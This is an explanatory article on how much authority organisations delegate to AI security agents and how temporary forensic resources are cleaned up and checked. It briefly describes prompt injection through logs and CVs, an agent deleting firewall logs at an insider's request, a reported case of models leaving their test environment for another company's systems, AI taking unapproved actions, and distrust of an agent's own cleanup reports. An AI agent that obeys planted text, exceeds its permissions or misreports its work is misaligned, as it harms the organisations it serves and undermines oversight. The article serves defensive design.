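# What autonomous security agents may do without asking, and how they must clean up afterwards

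## Security agents, standing permission and temporary resources

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them, together with its tools. An organisation may staff its own SOC or hire a provider. Many are now working out how much of the job they can hand to security agents. These are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that investigate or respond to security events by using tools, such as those for searching logs or sending commands to a cloud provider. Someone has to decide what an agent may do before a person has looked at the case. Someone also has to make sure that anything the agent creates while investigating, such as disk copies, temporary machines and passwords, is removed afterwards.

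### From alert to recovery

A SOC monitors events. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules, or that imminently threatens to do one of these. Events vastly outnumber incidents, so monitoring tools filter the events and raise an alert when something matches a known sign of attack or departs from normal activity.

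An analyst then triages the alert, which means checking whether it is real and how urgent it is. If it is real, the analyst investigates what happened, in what order, on which machines, and how the attacker got in. Much of this work is gathering information. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told the trade outlet IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour on it before making any judgement.

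Containment stops the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or disabling an account. Eradication removes whatever the attacker planted and closes the way in. Recovery restores systems to normal, from clean backups or by rebuilding them. When NIST issued the previous edition of its guide in 2012, a response usually ended within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues.

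People in a SOC do not all have the same powers either, and an analyst who is technically able to switch off the payroll system may not have the authority to do it. The NIST guide recommends a written policy that names the roles with authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that senior leaders may keep the biggest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service, for themselves.

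### What a language model adds

Security tools have long acted without asking. Firewalls block traffic automatically, and orchestration tools run fixed response procedures. In each case, a person specified the condition and the response beforehand, and the tool carries out the response whenever the condition occurs.

A security agent starts with a goal and a set of tools. Its language model reads the result of each step and chooses the next one. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say such systems pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified and make long-term plans. Some also start other agents to handle parts of the task.

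When a machine contacts a suspicious address, a fixed script might block the address and open a ticket every time. An agent might look up which program made the connection, find that someone installed it minutes after an unusual login, and then search the company's other machines for the same login. Nobody has to write that sequence in advance, which makes agents attractive for cases that no one foresaw. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* includes working out recovery steps for incidents outside existing automation in its list of uses for AI.

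The drawback is that agents are less predictable. The six agencies point out that an agent may act differently from one run to the next, even when its instructions look identical, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding information changes. A successful rehearsal is therefore weaker evidence of how the next run will go than it would be for a script.

An agent's authority is what it may do, and its autonomy is how independently it may do it. Two agents can have the same authority to isolate a server, but one acts on its own findings while the other proposes the step to an analyst and waits. For the first agent, isolation is a pre-authorised action, which it may take within stated limits without asking a person each time. The second needs case-by-case approval, meaning a person must allow each particular action before it takes effect. Pre-authorisation also involves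 a human decision, but the person makes it earlier and for a class of cases, without having seen the specific one.

### Standing permission before AI

IT departments have used this kind of permission for decades. *Continuous Delivery and ITIL* (2010) describes the problem it addresses: in many large organisations, a proposed change waited several days or more for approval. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance for running IT services, distinguishes three types of change. A normal change goes through a formal request and review, often before a board of advisers. An emergency change has its own procedure. A standard change is low-risk, and the organisation authorises it in advance. The article's example, from the ITIL literature, is a routine adjustment to an application for seasonal variation in use.

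Metro State's *Change Management*, a page of a university's IT department, gives four marks of a standard change:

- a defined event triggers it;
- the tasks are well known, documented and proven;
- authority comes in advance;
- the risk is usually low.

Accounts differ on how much approval a standard change needs. In the 2010 article, someone close to the work approves each one, and the change is still recorded. In the software company BMC's description of the later ITIL 4, staff carry out such changes without additional authorisation, so only this version gives them full standing permission.

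The article also argues that far more changes should count as standard and so be permitted in advance. Its author thought operations staff resisted this because a bad software release was hard to undo. The proposed remedy was thorough automated testing before a release and an easy way to undo it afterwards, either by restoring the previous version or by rebuilding the environment from scratch. On this view, a team earns standing permission partly by being able to reverse its mistakes.

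Security teams arrived at something similar through playbooks, which began as instructions for people on how to handle a given kind of incident. In 2019, a committee at the standards consortium OASIS Open, the *Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) for Cyber Security TC*, began developing playbooks that machines could read, and OASIS Open approved the second version of the format four years later. In that version, *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (OASIS Open, 2023), a playbook groups the steps of a response with the commands that carry them out and the targets they apply to.

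In NIST's guide, Nelson and colleagues now treat automatic containment as ordinary. They suggest that organisations consider letting their tools quarantine malicious software or move a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also suggest authorising outside parties in advance, so that an internet provider, for example, can act on the organisation's behalf against a flood of hostile traffic. They say the contract should state the provider's authority and any restrictions on it. This arrangement is probably the closest precedent for a security agent, because the organisation gives standing permission to an actor outside its own staff.

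The second item on the university's list, a proven procedure, does not carry over to agents. Standard changes and playbooks both rely on a procedure that people have already written and tried. An agent puts its procedure together as it goes, so a company cannot approve the procedure in advance. The company can instead approve individual actions and set limits on the systems, data, time and money involved. Those limits are the agent's permission scope. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", which is close to the old test for a standard change without the requirement for a proven procedure.

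### An alert at 03:00

A hypothetical company sells goods through a website that runs on a cloud server. At 03:00 the company receives an alert that this server is contacting a known malicious address. It has one analyst on call, who is asleep, and a security agent that runs all night.

The alert could mean that an intruder controls the server and is sending out customer data. It could also mean very little, because internet addresses change hands and lists of malicious ones go out of date. The work the company has delegated to the agent has five stages.

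1. A person grants permission. This happened weeks ago, in office hours. The head of security decided that for alerts of this type the agent may copy the server's disk into a forensic environment (an isolated set of accounts, networks and machines for examining copies of suspect systems) and turn on extra monitoring. Taking the server offline is not on the list. For that, the agent must wake the analyst.

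2. The agent acts. It copies the disk, starts a temporary machine on which to examine the copy, and switches on more detailed logging for the server.

3. The company's systems record the action: each command, its time, its result and the permission that covered it. NIST's guide asks for such a record of every investigation, with protection against tampering.

4. The temporary resources go. A temporary resource is anything the agent creates or changes for one investigation and that should not outlast it. Here that includes the examining machine, the password that opened it and the extra logging. The disk copy goes too, unless the company needs it as evidence.

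5. Someone checks the removal. The check has to come from a person or a program other than the agent, because the agent's own report that it deleted a machine is weak proof. The command may have failed, or the agent may have lost track of something it made an hour earlier.

The fourth stage has a precedent in human practice. Nelson and colleagues suggest choosing containment measures partly by how long they should last, and mention an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. A disk copy made at 03:00 needs an end date just as much, and is easier to forget than a workaround because it sits in a separate account and doesn't interfere with anyone's work.

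### Delay against error

If the agent has to ask before every step, the analyst must wake up, log in, read the evidence and decide. An intruder can use that time. The NIST guide makes the point about teams that hold off containment on purpose, in order to watch an attacker: the attacker may gain further access or break into other systems meanwhile. Time lost waiting for a signature is no safer. Slankamenac told IT-Online that a company can automate the whole investigation and still leave the response sitting with one person who has to approve it. He would have business leaders name the processes that can tolerate immediate action, and accept that perhaps one or two per cent of those actions will be mistakes that someone reverses by hand. (That figure illustrates a tolerance for error. It is not a measurement of how often agents go wrong.)

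Acting wrongly can also do harm. If the company had let the agent take the server offline and the list of addresses had been out of date, the shop would have closed needlessly. Other errors are harder to notice. The disk copy may contain customer records and stored passwords, so if the forensic account is badly protected, or the temporary password keeps working for months, the next intruder has a second target. An agent can also do damage by following instructions too readily. In one scenario from the six agencies' guidance, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

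Official advice is both cautious and encouraging. The joint guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) on 27 May, envisages a larger role, with AI running several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. In July the Australian Signals Directorate called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders while repeating its call for approval points and for actions that people can reverse. These positions are compatible as long as the pre-authorised part of the work stays small, but the 03:00 case is already hard to reconcile with both. Copying a disk interrupts nothing and the company can delete the copy, but copying a disk full of customer records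 is hardly a non-sensitive task.

Security agents are also exposed to prompt injection, because they spend their time reading material that attackers wrote. Prompt injection is text hidden in such material that the agent then follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent the attack, because a language model doesn't inherently distinguish the data it reads from the instructions it receives.

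An attacker can easily plant instructions in the web server's logs, since they can contain text that any visitor sent to the site. The attacker might write that the alert is a known false alarm, or that the agent should switch the monitoring off. David C recommends designing for the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call, and constraining those tools with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. By that standard, an intruder might get the agent to do anything the head of security allows it to do without asking, even while the analyst is asleep.

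## Which actions can be allowed in advance

At the invented company, the head of security lets the agent copy a disk and turn on extra monitoring, but a person has to decide whether to take the server offline. The choice looks sensible, but ease of reversal can't fully explain it, because an analyst can reconnect a server in a minute but can't undo a leak of the disk copy. A company that delegates dozens of actions needs a more explicit way of sorting them.

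### A separate decision for each kind of action

The Security Autonomy Matrix is a table where security managers record what they have delegated to AI. An agent can deserve more freedom for some kinds of action than for others, so the manager first sorts its actions into five classes.

| Class | What it covers | At 03:00, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking things up | Searching the server's logs |
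| Write | Changes that the agent itself can put back, with no backup needed | Turning on extra logging, or cutting the server off from the network |
| Send | Messages to people outside the team | Emailing a customer |
| Spend | Money, paid computing time, usage quotas | Renting a temporary machine |
| Delete | Removing things, or ending something that only a backup or a rebuild can bring back | Stopping the suspicious program |

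Mistakes in these classes cause different kinds of harm. Searching the wrong log changes nothing, but an agent that can search every log may expose a lot of private data. Nobody can take back a sent email, and an agent can use up a budget before anyone checks the bill. A wrong deletion may be permanent, which is a problem when the agent also has to clean up after itself.

The manager then gives each class a level of autonomy. The levels are adapted from the scale that the engineering body SAE uses for self-driving cars:

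- level 0: a person does the work without AI;
- level 1: the AI advises or drafts, and a person acts;
- level 2: the AI carries out an action once a person has approved it;
- level 3: the AI acts within set limits and passes exceptions to a person;
- level 4: the AI acts alone, and a person audits the results later.

Case-by-case approval is level 2, and pre-authorisation begins at level 3.

Each row of the matrix covers one workflow. It lists the levels, the person who answers for the AI's actions, and the point at which someone can approve, override or reverse those actions. It also lists the harm that could still happen, the safeguard that limits that harm, and the events that would reopen the decision.

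A row for the 03:00 alert might give the agent level 4 for searching the server's logs, level 3 for extra logging and for renting one temporary machine, and level 2 for taking the server offline. The head of security is accountable for all these actions. The remaining harm is a leak of customer records from the disk copy, which isolating the forensic environment limits. If staff had to reverse two of the agent's actions within three months, the company would review the row.

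That row already departs from the five classes, because extra logging and taking the server offline have different levels even though both are writes. A manager can use the matrix to see which decisions to make and write down, but still has to estimate how much damage each mistake would do.

### Where technical designs draw the line

Three research papers from 2026 propose rules that software could apply. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) covers agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many machines. It sorts an agent's tools by whether they observe, propose a change for a person to review, act directly, or delete. Permission then depends on where the agent is working. On development systems, it may make changes freely. On staging systems, where a company rehearses a release, it may act but must notify someone.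 On production systems, which serve real customers, it needs approval for any change and may not delete anything.

Podala Narasimha also points out that a tool's name is a poor guide to its danger. An agent might use the same command to increase the number of running copies of a shop's checkout program from four to five, which is routine, or to cut it from four to zero, which closes the shop. A rule therefore has to cover both the command and the values the agent puts into it. The framework is only a proposal, and the paper reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks or what it costs to run.

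*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) sorts actions into three tiers. The system gathers information without asking. It carries out reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second language model has checked the reasoning. It takes irreversible steps only after an analyst clicks a button. The paper is inconsistent about the middle tier, because elsewhere it requires a human click before any change to infrastructure.

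The researchers tested parts of SENTINEL-RL on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a red team (people who attack a system to test it). On eight days of records that the system had not seen in training, 91% of its alarms were correct and it caught 87% of the attack events. It took a median of 6.3 seconds to go from the first sign of trouble to a written recommendation. According to the abstract, that time includes human approval, but the breakdown by stage has no entry for it. The researchers did not test the tiers. The trained part of the system chooses only among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, so it never had to choose a containment measure.

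Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, rank the possible responses by a score:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Roy and Singh's system refers a planned response to an analyst if it would heavily disrupt the business, and otherwise may act alone. They worked through one case, in which an intruder has stolen a finance employee's password and is moving from a workstation towards a database server. Isolating the workstation scored 0.599, disabling the employee's account 0.498 and only watching 0.105. The case used an artificial network of 50 machines, and the system carried out its responses only as dry runs. It shows that the software can rank responses, but not whether isolation would have stopped the intruder or how much it would have disrupted the finance department.

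These schemes differ on disconnecting a machine, one of the most common containment measures. Vallabhaneni and colleagues list it among the irreversible steps that need a person's approval. In the matrix, it is a recoverable write. Roy and Singh rate its business impact at 0.15 for a finance workstation, which makes it their first choice. Slankamenac of Dariel, who told IT-Online that authority should narrow as consequences grow, would let an agent isolate a single device with little or no approval. The schemes probably differ because they were written with different machines in mind. Disconnecting a laptop inconveniences one employee, while disconnecting a server may stop work that nobody can make up later.

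### Reversible does not mean harmless

Suppose the agent at the invented company finds signs that an intruder has used a service account, which is an account a program uses to log in to other systems. The agent disables the account at 03:10. The program that sends the night's orders to the warehouse at 04:00 uses that account, so the orders don't arrive, and the courier leaves at 06:00 without the parcels. At 07:30 an employee notices that the warehouse has no orders, and the analyst switches the account back on with one click. The account is exactly as it was, but several hundred parcels are a day late, and some customers cancel.

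The analyst could restore the setting but could not recover the lost hours. The harm also grows until someone notices the mistake, which can take a long time at night. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, similarly warns that its procedure for containing a suspect cloud server can make applications unavailable and may change how a group of servers grows and shrinks with demand.

An action can also be undone by accident. Microsoft warns customers about scripts that regularly check that every current employee has a working account. Such a script could switch a disabled account back on while the attack is still under way.

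Companies can make many actions easier to undo by choosing a milder version. For example, an agent can disable an unused firewall rule instead of deleting it, because staff might have to reconstruct a deleted rule from memory. In the SENTINEL-RL design, the agent must write a script to reverse each action before proposing the action. A time limit also helps, because isolation that ends after two hours limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices overnight.

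Blast radius is how many systems or people, or how much data, one wrong action can affect. It is separate from how easily the action can be undone. If an agent disconnects the server that translates internet names into addresses, an analyst can reconnect it as quickly as a laptop, but most of the company's software stops working in the meantime. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose trying each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network first, partly to catch this mistake. Microsoft lets customers specify which remote response actions its tools may take on their most sensitive machines, to prevent accidental and malicious disruption.

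Repetition also enlarges the blast radius. Isolating one laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but isolating 500 in one morning stops the office from working. A company that permits an action should therefore also limit how many times an hour the agent may take it.

The last common criterion is confidence in the alert, which isn't enough by itself. An alert that is right 90% of the time is easily reliable enough to justify isolating a laptop, but may be far too unreliable to justify isolating a payment server. To decide how much confidence an action requires, a company has to weigh the chance of being right against the harm of being wrong.

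### A threshold for acting at once

Let p be the chance that an alert is true. If it is true, acting now avoids a loss L, which is the damage the attacker would do between now and the moment approval arrives. If it is false, acting causes a cost D, which covers the disruption and the work of undoing it. Over many similar alerts, acting at once saves p·L on average and costs (1 − p)·D. The agent should act without waiting when

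p·L > (1 − p)·D

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(L + D) > D, so the threshold is

p* = D / (L + D)

In an example with invented figures, an infected laptop might let an intruder do $20,000 of damage before an analyst responds, and isolating a healthy laptop costs $300 in lost work and support time. Isolation then has the lower expected cost when the probability of infection is above 300 / 20,300, or about 1.5%. An intruder on a payment server might do the same damage, but taking a healthy server offline costs $400,000 in lost sales, so the threshold is 400,000 / 420,000, or about 95%.

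An alert with a 10% chance of being true therefore justifies isolating the laptop, which would save an average of $1,730. Isolating the payment server on the same alert would lose an average of $358,000.

L depends on how long approval takes. During office hours an analyst might answer within minutes, so waiting would cost only $1,000 in the laptop case and the threshold would rise to 23%. A company could reasonably give its agent more authority at night than during the day.

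A threshold of 1.5% also looks too low in practice. An agent acting right at that threshold would isolate about 66 healthy laptops for every infected one. Each mistake is assumed to cost $300, but staff who keep losing their connection will complain, and some will look for ways around the system. Vallabhaneni and colleagues say that too many false alarms are likely to lead engineers to abandon the tool, among other effects. D rises with every recent mistake, so a sensible company would set its threshold well above 1.5%.

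The derivation leaves out the disruption caused by isolating a machine that is infected. That is fair if the analyst would have approved the isolation anyway, since the same disruption would then have happened a little later. But the analyst might have preferred to watch the intruder for an hour or to block a single address, and then acting early has a downside even when the alert is true.

The value of p also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of alerts rated at 90% turn out to be true. For the payment server, a small error in p can change whether the agent should act at once. Acting at once gains $7,400 on average if the real chance is 97%, but loses $22,000 if it is 90%. SENTINEL-RL's 91% would be below the threshold for acting even if it held up outside the test data.

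A language model's stated confidence is an even weaker basis for allowing an action in advance. In Roy and Singh's example, GPT-4 proposed three explanations of the alert, with confidence scores of 0.74, 0.52 and 0.21. These add up to 1.47, so they can't be the probabilities of three mutually exclusive explanations.

Their ranking formula has the same form as the rule, with 0.7 in place of p and 0.3 in place of 1 − p. But these weights reflect a company's tolerance for risk and don't change with the strength of the alert. Using a 10% chance that the alert is true instead, with the other inputs unchanged, gives isolation a score of −0.043 and monitoring 0.015, so monitoring ranks first.

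A more serious weakness is that the rule treats false alerts as accidents, although an attacker who learns what triggers the agent can cause them on purpose. Someone who wants the shop offline could make the payment server look infected so that the agent takes it offline. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, warns in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that in certain conditions an attacker could use an automatic response feature to disable all user accounts. An alert's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy once an attacker has a reason to fake it, and the attacker will choose the targets where D is largest.

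### Official caution and the case for speed

The joint guidance of May 2026, which the Australian Signals Directorate published with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, emphasises D most. It tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to classify their actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand. Examples of serious errors include resetting systems and deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

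The guidance also calls for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from gradually taking on riskier work. The reason given is that security practices and evaluation methods are still immature, so organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice on 24 July, after OpenAI's models left their testing environment during a test and entered another company's systems. The notice advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to widen the agent's autonomy, privileges and scope only as their confidence and safeguards mature. This allows more delegation over time than the May wording suggests, although high-impact and sensitive actions still need approval.

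Practitioners who argue for speed, such as Slankamenac, emphasize L. He would let an agent isolate a single laptop or block a known malicious domain within seconds when the evidence is clear. He would rather people used their judgement to set policies and thresholds and to decide the few consequential approvals. There are some actions he would never let the agent take.

Vendors report similar successes. Microsoft says that automatically isolating a machine stopped an attack on the company QNET, in which an intruder used a legitimate Windows tool to download malicious software. But Microsoft chose this example, and a single case can't show how often the same feature isolates healthy machines.

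The two camps largely agree about laptops, since isolating one is low-risk and quick to reverse. They disagree about systems where both L and D are large. Suppose the suspected intruder on the payment server is copying card details, and the delay would cost $2 million instead of $20,000. The threshold falls from 95% to about 17%, so under the rule the agent should shut the server down even in some cases where there is probably no intruder. The official advice would still require someone to wake the analyst for a decision.

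The official position is easier to defend when p is unreliable because the agent is new, the alert is poorly tested or an attacker may be faking the signs. A company that doesn't know how often its agent will be wrong can still limit the damage from each mistake, but some real attacks will run longer as a result.

The company can often avoid the dilemma by authorising a smaller action in advance. For example, the agent might block only the payment server's connection to the suspicious address instead of taking the server offline. Suppose a wrong block costs $2,000 because a legitimate service used that address, and a right one avoids only $8,000 of damage because the intruder may switch to another address. The threshold is then 20%. The agent can slow the theft at once while the analyst decides whether to shut down the server.

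### What products do by default

Microsoft Defender, a family of security products, has a built-in feature called automatic attack disruption that acts without asking. It can cut off a suspicious device's communications, disable a user's account, or stop a suspect identity from reaching protected devices while leaving the account active. A version that isolates a compromised device from most of the network has been in preview since May 2026, according to Microsoft's release notes. The isolation is time-limited, and staff can end it sooner.

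Attack disruption uses a mixture of statistical models, including small language models, and chooses its actions from a fixed set. It is closer to a very elaborate playbook than to an agent that plans its own investigation. Its default settings still show how much authority a vendor expects customers to delegate.

Microsoft justifies the default by citing a confidence level of at least 99%, measured on its own production data, and customers' ability to undo every action. If the 99% held for the payment server, the rule above would justify acting there too, since the threshold was 95%. But the figure describes how Microsoft's detectors perform in general, and one company's unusual payment server may set them off more often. Undoing an action also doesn't erase the harm from the interruption, as the service account example showed.

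Customers can exempt particular accounts, device groups and internet addresses, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. Customers who want to turn off attack disruption entirely have to open a support case and give a reason. Microsoft states that attack disruption still acts without approval on device groups set to a "semi" level of automation, which customers may choose because they expect a person to approve each response. Only "no automated response" exempts a group from automatic containment.

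Defender also has a separate function that investigates and removes suspicious files. Full automation became the default for organisations that signed up from 16 August 2020, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft's reasons for the change included more accurate detection and the option to undo any removal. Microsoft adds that over a year, customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers with lower levels. Customers chose their own settings, so the groups may differ in other ways, and the comparison leaves out how many harmless files the tool removed.

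AWS sells a service called Security Incident Response, in which AI gathers and analyses evidence, and the company's engineers can help with the response, according to AWS's answers to common questions. Containment here might mean isolating a machine or replacing stolen credentials. AWS's *Contain*, a page of the service's documentation, explains that this part is off until the customer grants the necessary permissions and states a preference, for instance through a support case. The customer has three options:

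- "Approval Required", the default, under which AWS contains nothing without explicit permission in each case;
- "Contain Confirmed", for resources that AWS has confirmed an attacker controls;
- "Contain Suspected", which extends to resources with a high likelihood of compromise.

The last two options are in effect two settings of the threshold, although AWS attaches no percentages to them. A customer can also choose an option for each cloud account, which overrides the organisation-wide setting. A company could put its payment server in a separate account and keep "Approval Required" there, while allowing "Contain Suspected" for machines whose interruption would do little harm.

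A customer who never opens the settings page therefore gets automatic containment from Microsoft but not from AWS. In both cases someone has decided whether to grant standing permission, but with Microsoft that person may not have been on the customer's staff.

### What organisations say they allow

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, described in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation, or change a production system, with nobody checking its work.

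The article names no sponsor. The only person it quotes is Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems and so has an interest in the finding that agents have too much access. The 70% figure also covers all AI, from chatbots that approve refunds to agents that rewrite firewall rules, so we can't tell from it how many companies let a security agent contain an attack on its own.

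Most survey respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. About a quarter also reported that an AI system had taken an action nobody had approved. Nandakumara's explanation is that defining a new agent's permissions is hard and nobody wants to disrupt a useful tool, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes."

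## Forensic environments and extra monitoring, step by step

In a cloud, copying a disk into a forensic environment or turning on extra monitoring can take half a dozen steps across several accounts, and some of those steps are riskier than these short descriptions suggest.

### Separate accounts and roles

Kauffman and Jakubowski's *Automate incident response and forensics* describes a forensic design for AWS customers and includes code they can install. The design uses separate cloud accounts, each with its own machines, data and permissions. What happens in one account normally can't affect another unless someone connects them. The suspect server stays in its own account. A security account runs the software that collects evidence, and a forensics account stores the evidence and runs the machines for examining it.

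This separation limits the damage if an examination goes wrong, for example if a malicious program on a disk copy starts running. It also keeps the investigation confidential and protects the evidence from an intruder who controls the server's account. Kauffman and Jakubowski also point out that AWS caps how much a customer can run in each account, so an intruder who has used up the allowance in the server's account can stop the company from starting an analysis machine there.

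The design also has two roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on. A Responder collects evidence and an Investigator analyses it, each with access to a different account. A company could give each role to a different agent, so that the agent that reads the attacker's files, and is therefore exposed to prompt injection, has no power over the web server.

### From a tag to an isolated server

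The process starts with a tag, which is a label on a cloud resource. When someone sets the server's "SecurityIncidentStatus" tag to "Analyze", the software goes through five steps:

1. It attaches a temporary role to the server, so that AWS's management service can run commands there and the server can read from AWS's file storage.
2. It notifies the security team in a chat channel.
3. It copies the server's memory and disk and stores the copies in the forensics account.
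4. It changes the tag to "Contain".
5. It isolates the server, with network rules that allow no traffic in or out and a role that denies every action.

Once the response has finished, AWS removes all the server's rights, including those from the first step.

An investigator can then examine the copies on an analysis machine in the forensics account. The machine's network has no internet connection, so a malicious program on a copy can't contact its operator or send data out. The forensic tools come preinstalled in a standard machine image, which is built in a second network that does have internet access. Kauffman and Jakubowski's design supports only Linux servers with one common type of processor, and they don't intend it to produce evidence for a court.

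Setting the tag leads to isolation automatically, even if the collection fails. An agent allowed only to set tags could therefore take the shop offline, which the head of security has reserved for the analyst. Kauffman and Jakubowski see an advantage in letting any account owner start the process with minimal knowledge, but at the invented company this would be a way around the policy. The company would have to split the workflow after the third step and make the rest wait for a person. AWS's *Cyber forensics* similarly advises readers to consider consulting the people affected before automation isolates a server.

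The disk copy also has several stages. It starts with a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk as it was at one moment. The cloud provider makes it from outside the server, so the website keeps running. In a separate disk-collection workflow, AWS makes three snapshots of each disk:

- the first is in the server's own account;
- the second is a copy of it, encrypted with the security team's key and shared with the security account;
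- the third is in the security account, because the shared copy still belongs to the server's account.

The workflow then turns the last snapshot into a new disk and attaches it to a temporary machine. That machine writes an exact image of the disk to the evidence store and shuts down. AWS says the workflow takes 11 minutes for a server with one 8-gigabyte disk, compared with 15 minutes by hand. For four such disks it still takes 11 minutes, because it handles them in parallel, while a person needs 70. These are AWS's own figures for very small disks, so a real web server would probably take longer.

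All this depends on the forensic team being able to decrypt the server's disk. If it can't, the permission the company gave its agent doesn't work. AWS advises customers to arrange decryption access beforehand, because changing the rules on an encryption key already in use can disrupt the business during an incident.

### Collecting before isolating

Investigators normally start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) puts the processor's registers and cache first, followed by memory and the lists of running programs and network connections, then temporary files, the disk, and finally backups. Memory can hold an attacker's program that was never written to disk and the keys to files that the attacker encrypted.

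Shutting the server down erases its memory. Brezinski and Killalea also warn that an attacker may have altered the shutdown procedure to destroy evidence, and they advise finishing the collection first.

Isolating a server leaves its memory intact, but some malicious programs wipe evidence when they lose their network connection. Reading the memory also requires running a program on the server and sending the result over the network, which is impossible if the server can't receive commands or send files. The disk is easier to copy because the provider can take a snapshot whether or not the server is isolated.

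Some guidance favors isolating the server before collecting evidence. Brezinski and Killalea also recommend removing outside routes for tampering before collection begins, because an attacker who is still connected can change the evidence. A 2017 log from aws_ir, an open-source response tool, lists isolating the server, then copying its disks and memory, and finally stopping it. Memory can be copied after isolation only if the collecting tool can still reach the server. When someone reports that a customer's server is attacking others, AWS re:Post's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* recommends stopping or isolating it immediately. Delaying that step to collect evidence would prolong the harm to others.

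So collecting first is a sensible default, but a company should abandon it when the damage from waiting outweighs the lost evidence. In the 03:00 case, collecting first adds little delay, because the agent isn't allowed to isolate the server anyway and can collect evidence while the analyst wakes up and logs in.

The intruder may stay connected after the analyst isolates the server. According to AWS's *Source containment*, changing a server's firewall rules (its "security group") blocks future traffic but doesn't close open connections. The analyst needs a second measure to interrupt those, such as a rule on the surrounding network.

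Collecting evidence can also damage it. If the server lacks AWS's command-line tool, Kauffman and Jakubowski's scripts download it from the internet and install it on the suspect machine. That overwrites some of the disk and memory they are about to copy and goes against Brezinski and Killalea's advice to change as little as possible. The company can avoid this by installing the tool on every server beforehand.

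The suspect server could also disappear before anyone copies it. Many websites run on a group of servers that automatically grows and shrinks with demand, and demand is low at 03:00. Shrinking the group may delete the suspect server and everything on it. The agent may therefore need permission to exclude that server from the shrinking, which permission to "copy the disk" doesn't cover.

### What AI investigation agents add

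Everything described so far is fixed automation. AI agents have started to make the judgements it leaves out, such as whether an alert makes sense and what to look at next.

AWS added an investigative agent to its Security Incident Response service on 21 November 2025 (AWS, 2025). When someone opens a case, the agent asks for missing details, such as the time a password leaked. It then searches the record of commands sent to AWS and the customer's permission settings, server details and spending. Spending is useful because an intruder who starts machines increases the bill. The agent puts the results into a timeline and a summary, which AWS says takes minutes.

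In AWS's example, a company finds one of its access keys in a public code repository. The agent traces what the intruder did with the key. People then decide whether to delete the key, remove the new role the intruder created and shut down the unauthorised machines. As AWS describes it, the agent reads and reports but does not copy disks or start analysis machines. The announcement gives no figures for how often the agent's summaries are right.

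AWS's second, newer agent is part of GuardDuty, the company's threat detection service, and has been in public preview since the summer of 2026. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Investigation (Preview)*, it examines an alert together with the last 90 days of related activity. It returns a risk level, a confidence level and recommended actions, including commands that the customer can run. It doesn't run them itself, and AWS recommends that a person review the analysis. In the documentation's sample result, the risk level is "Critical" even though, according to the accompanying explanation, no live resources are compromised, so a reviewer should read more than the rating.

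A customer can start these investigations automatically when an alert arrives, but the preview allows only ten per account per day and a hundred in total. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Amazon GuardDuty Investigation Agent to Automate Threat Triage* (2026) describes these limits as enough for analysts trying out the preview but not for automated response.

The security company Wiz comes closer to automatic collection. Wiz's *AI-Powered Forensics, at Cloud Speed* announces the public preview of a product that uses a sensor already installed on the customer's machines. When the sensor detects suspicious behaviour, it saves the relevant files, scripts and program details, and AI analyses them. For serious incidents, people can save full snapshots to a forensics account. Wiz says it is working towards an agent that decides for itself to collect more evidence.

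The invented company's agent copies disks and starts machines, so it has more authority than the AI in any of these three products is described as having. The company could still build it cautiously by letting the agent choose only when to start a fixed workflow and which target to run it on. People could test and approve the workflow in advance, as they would for a standard change.

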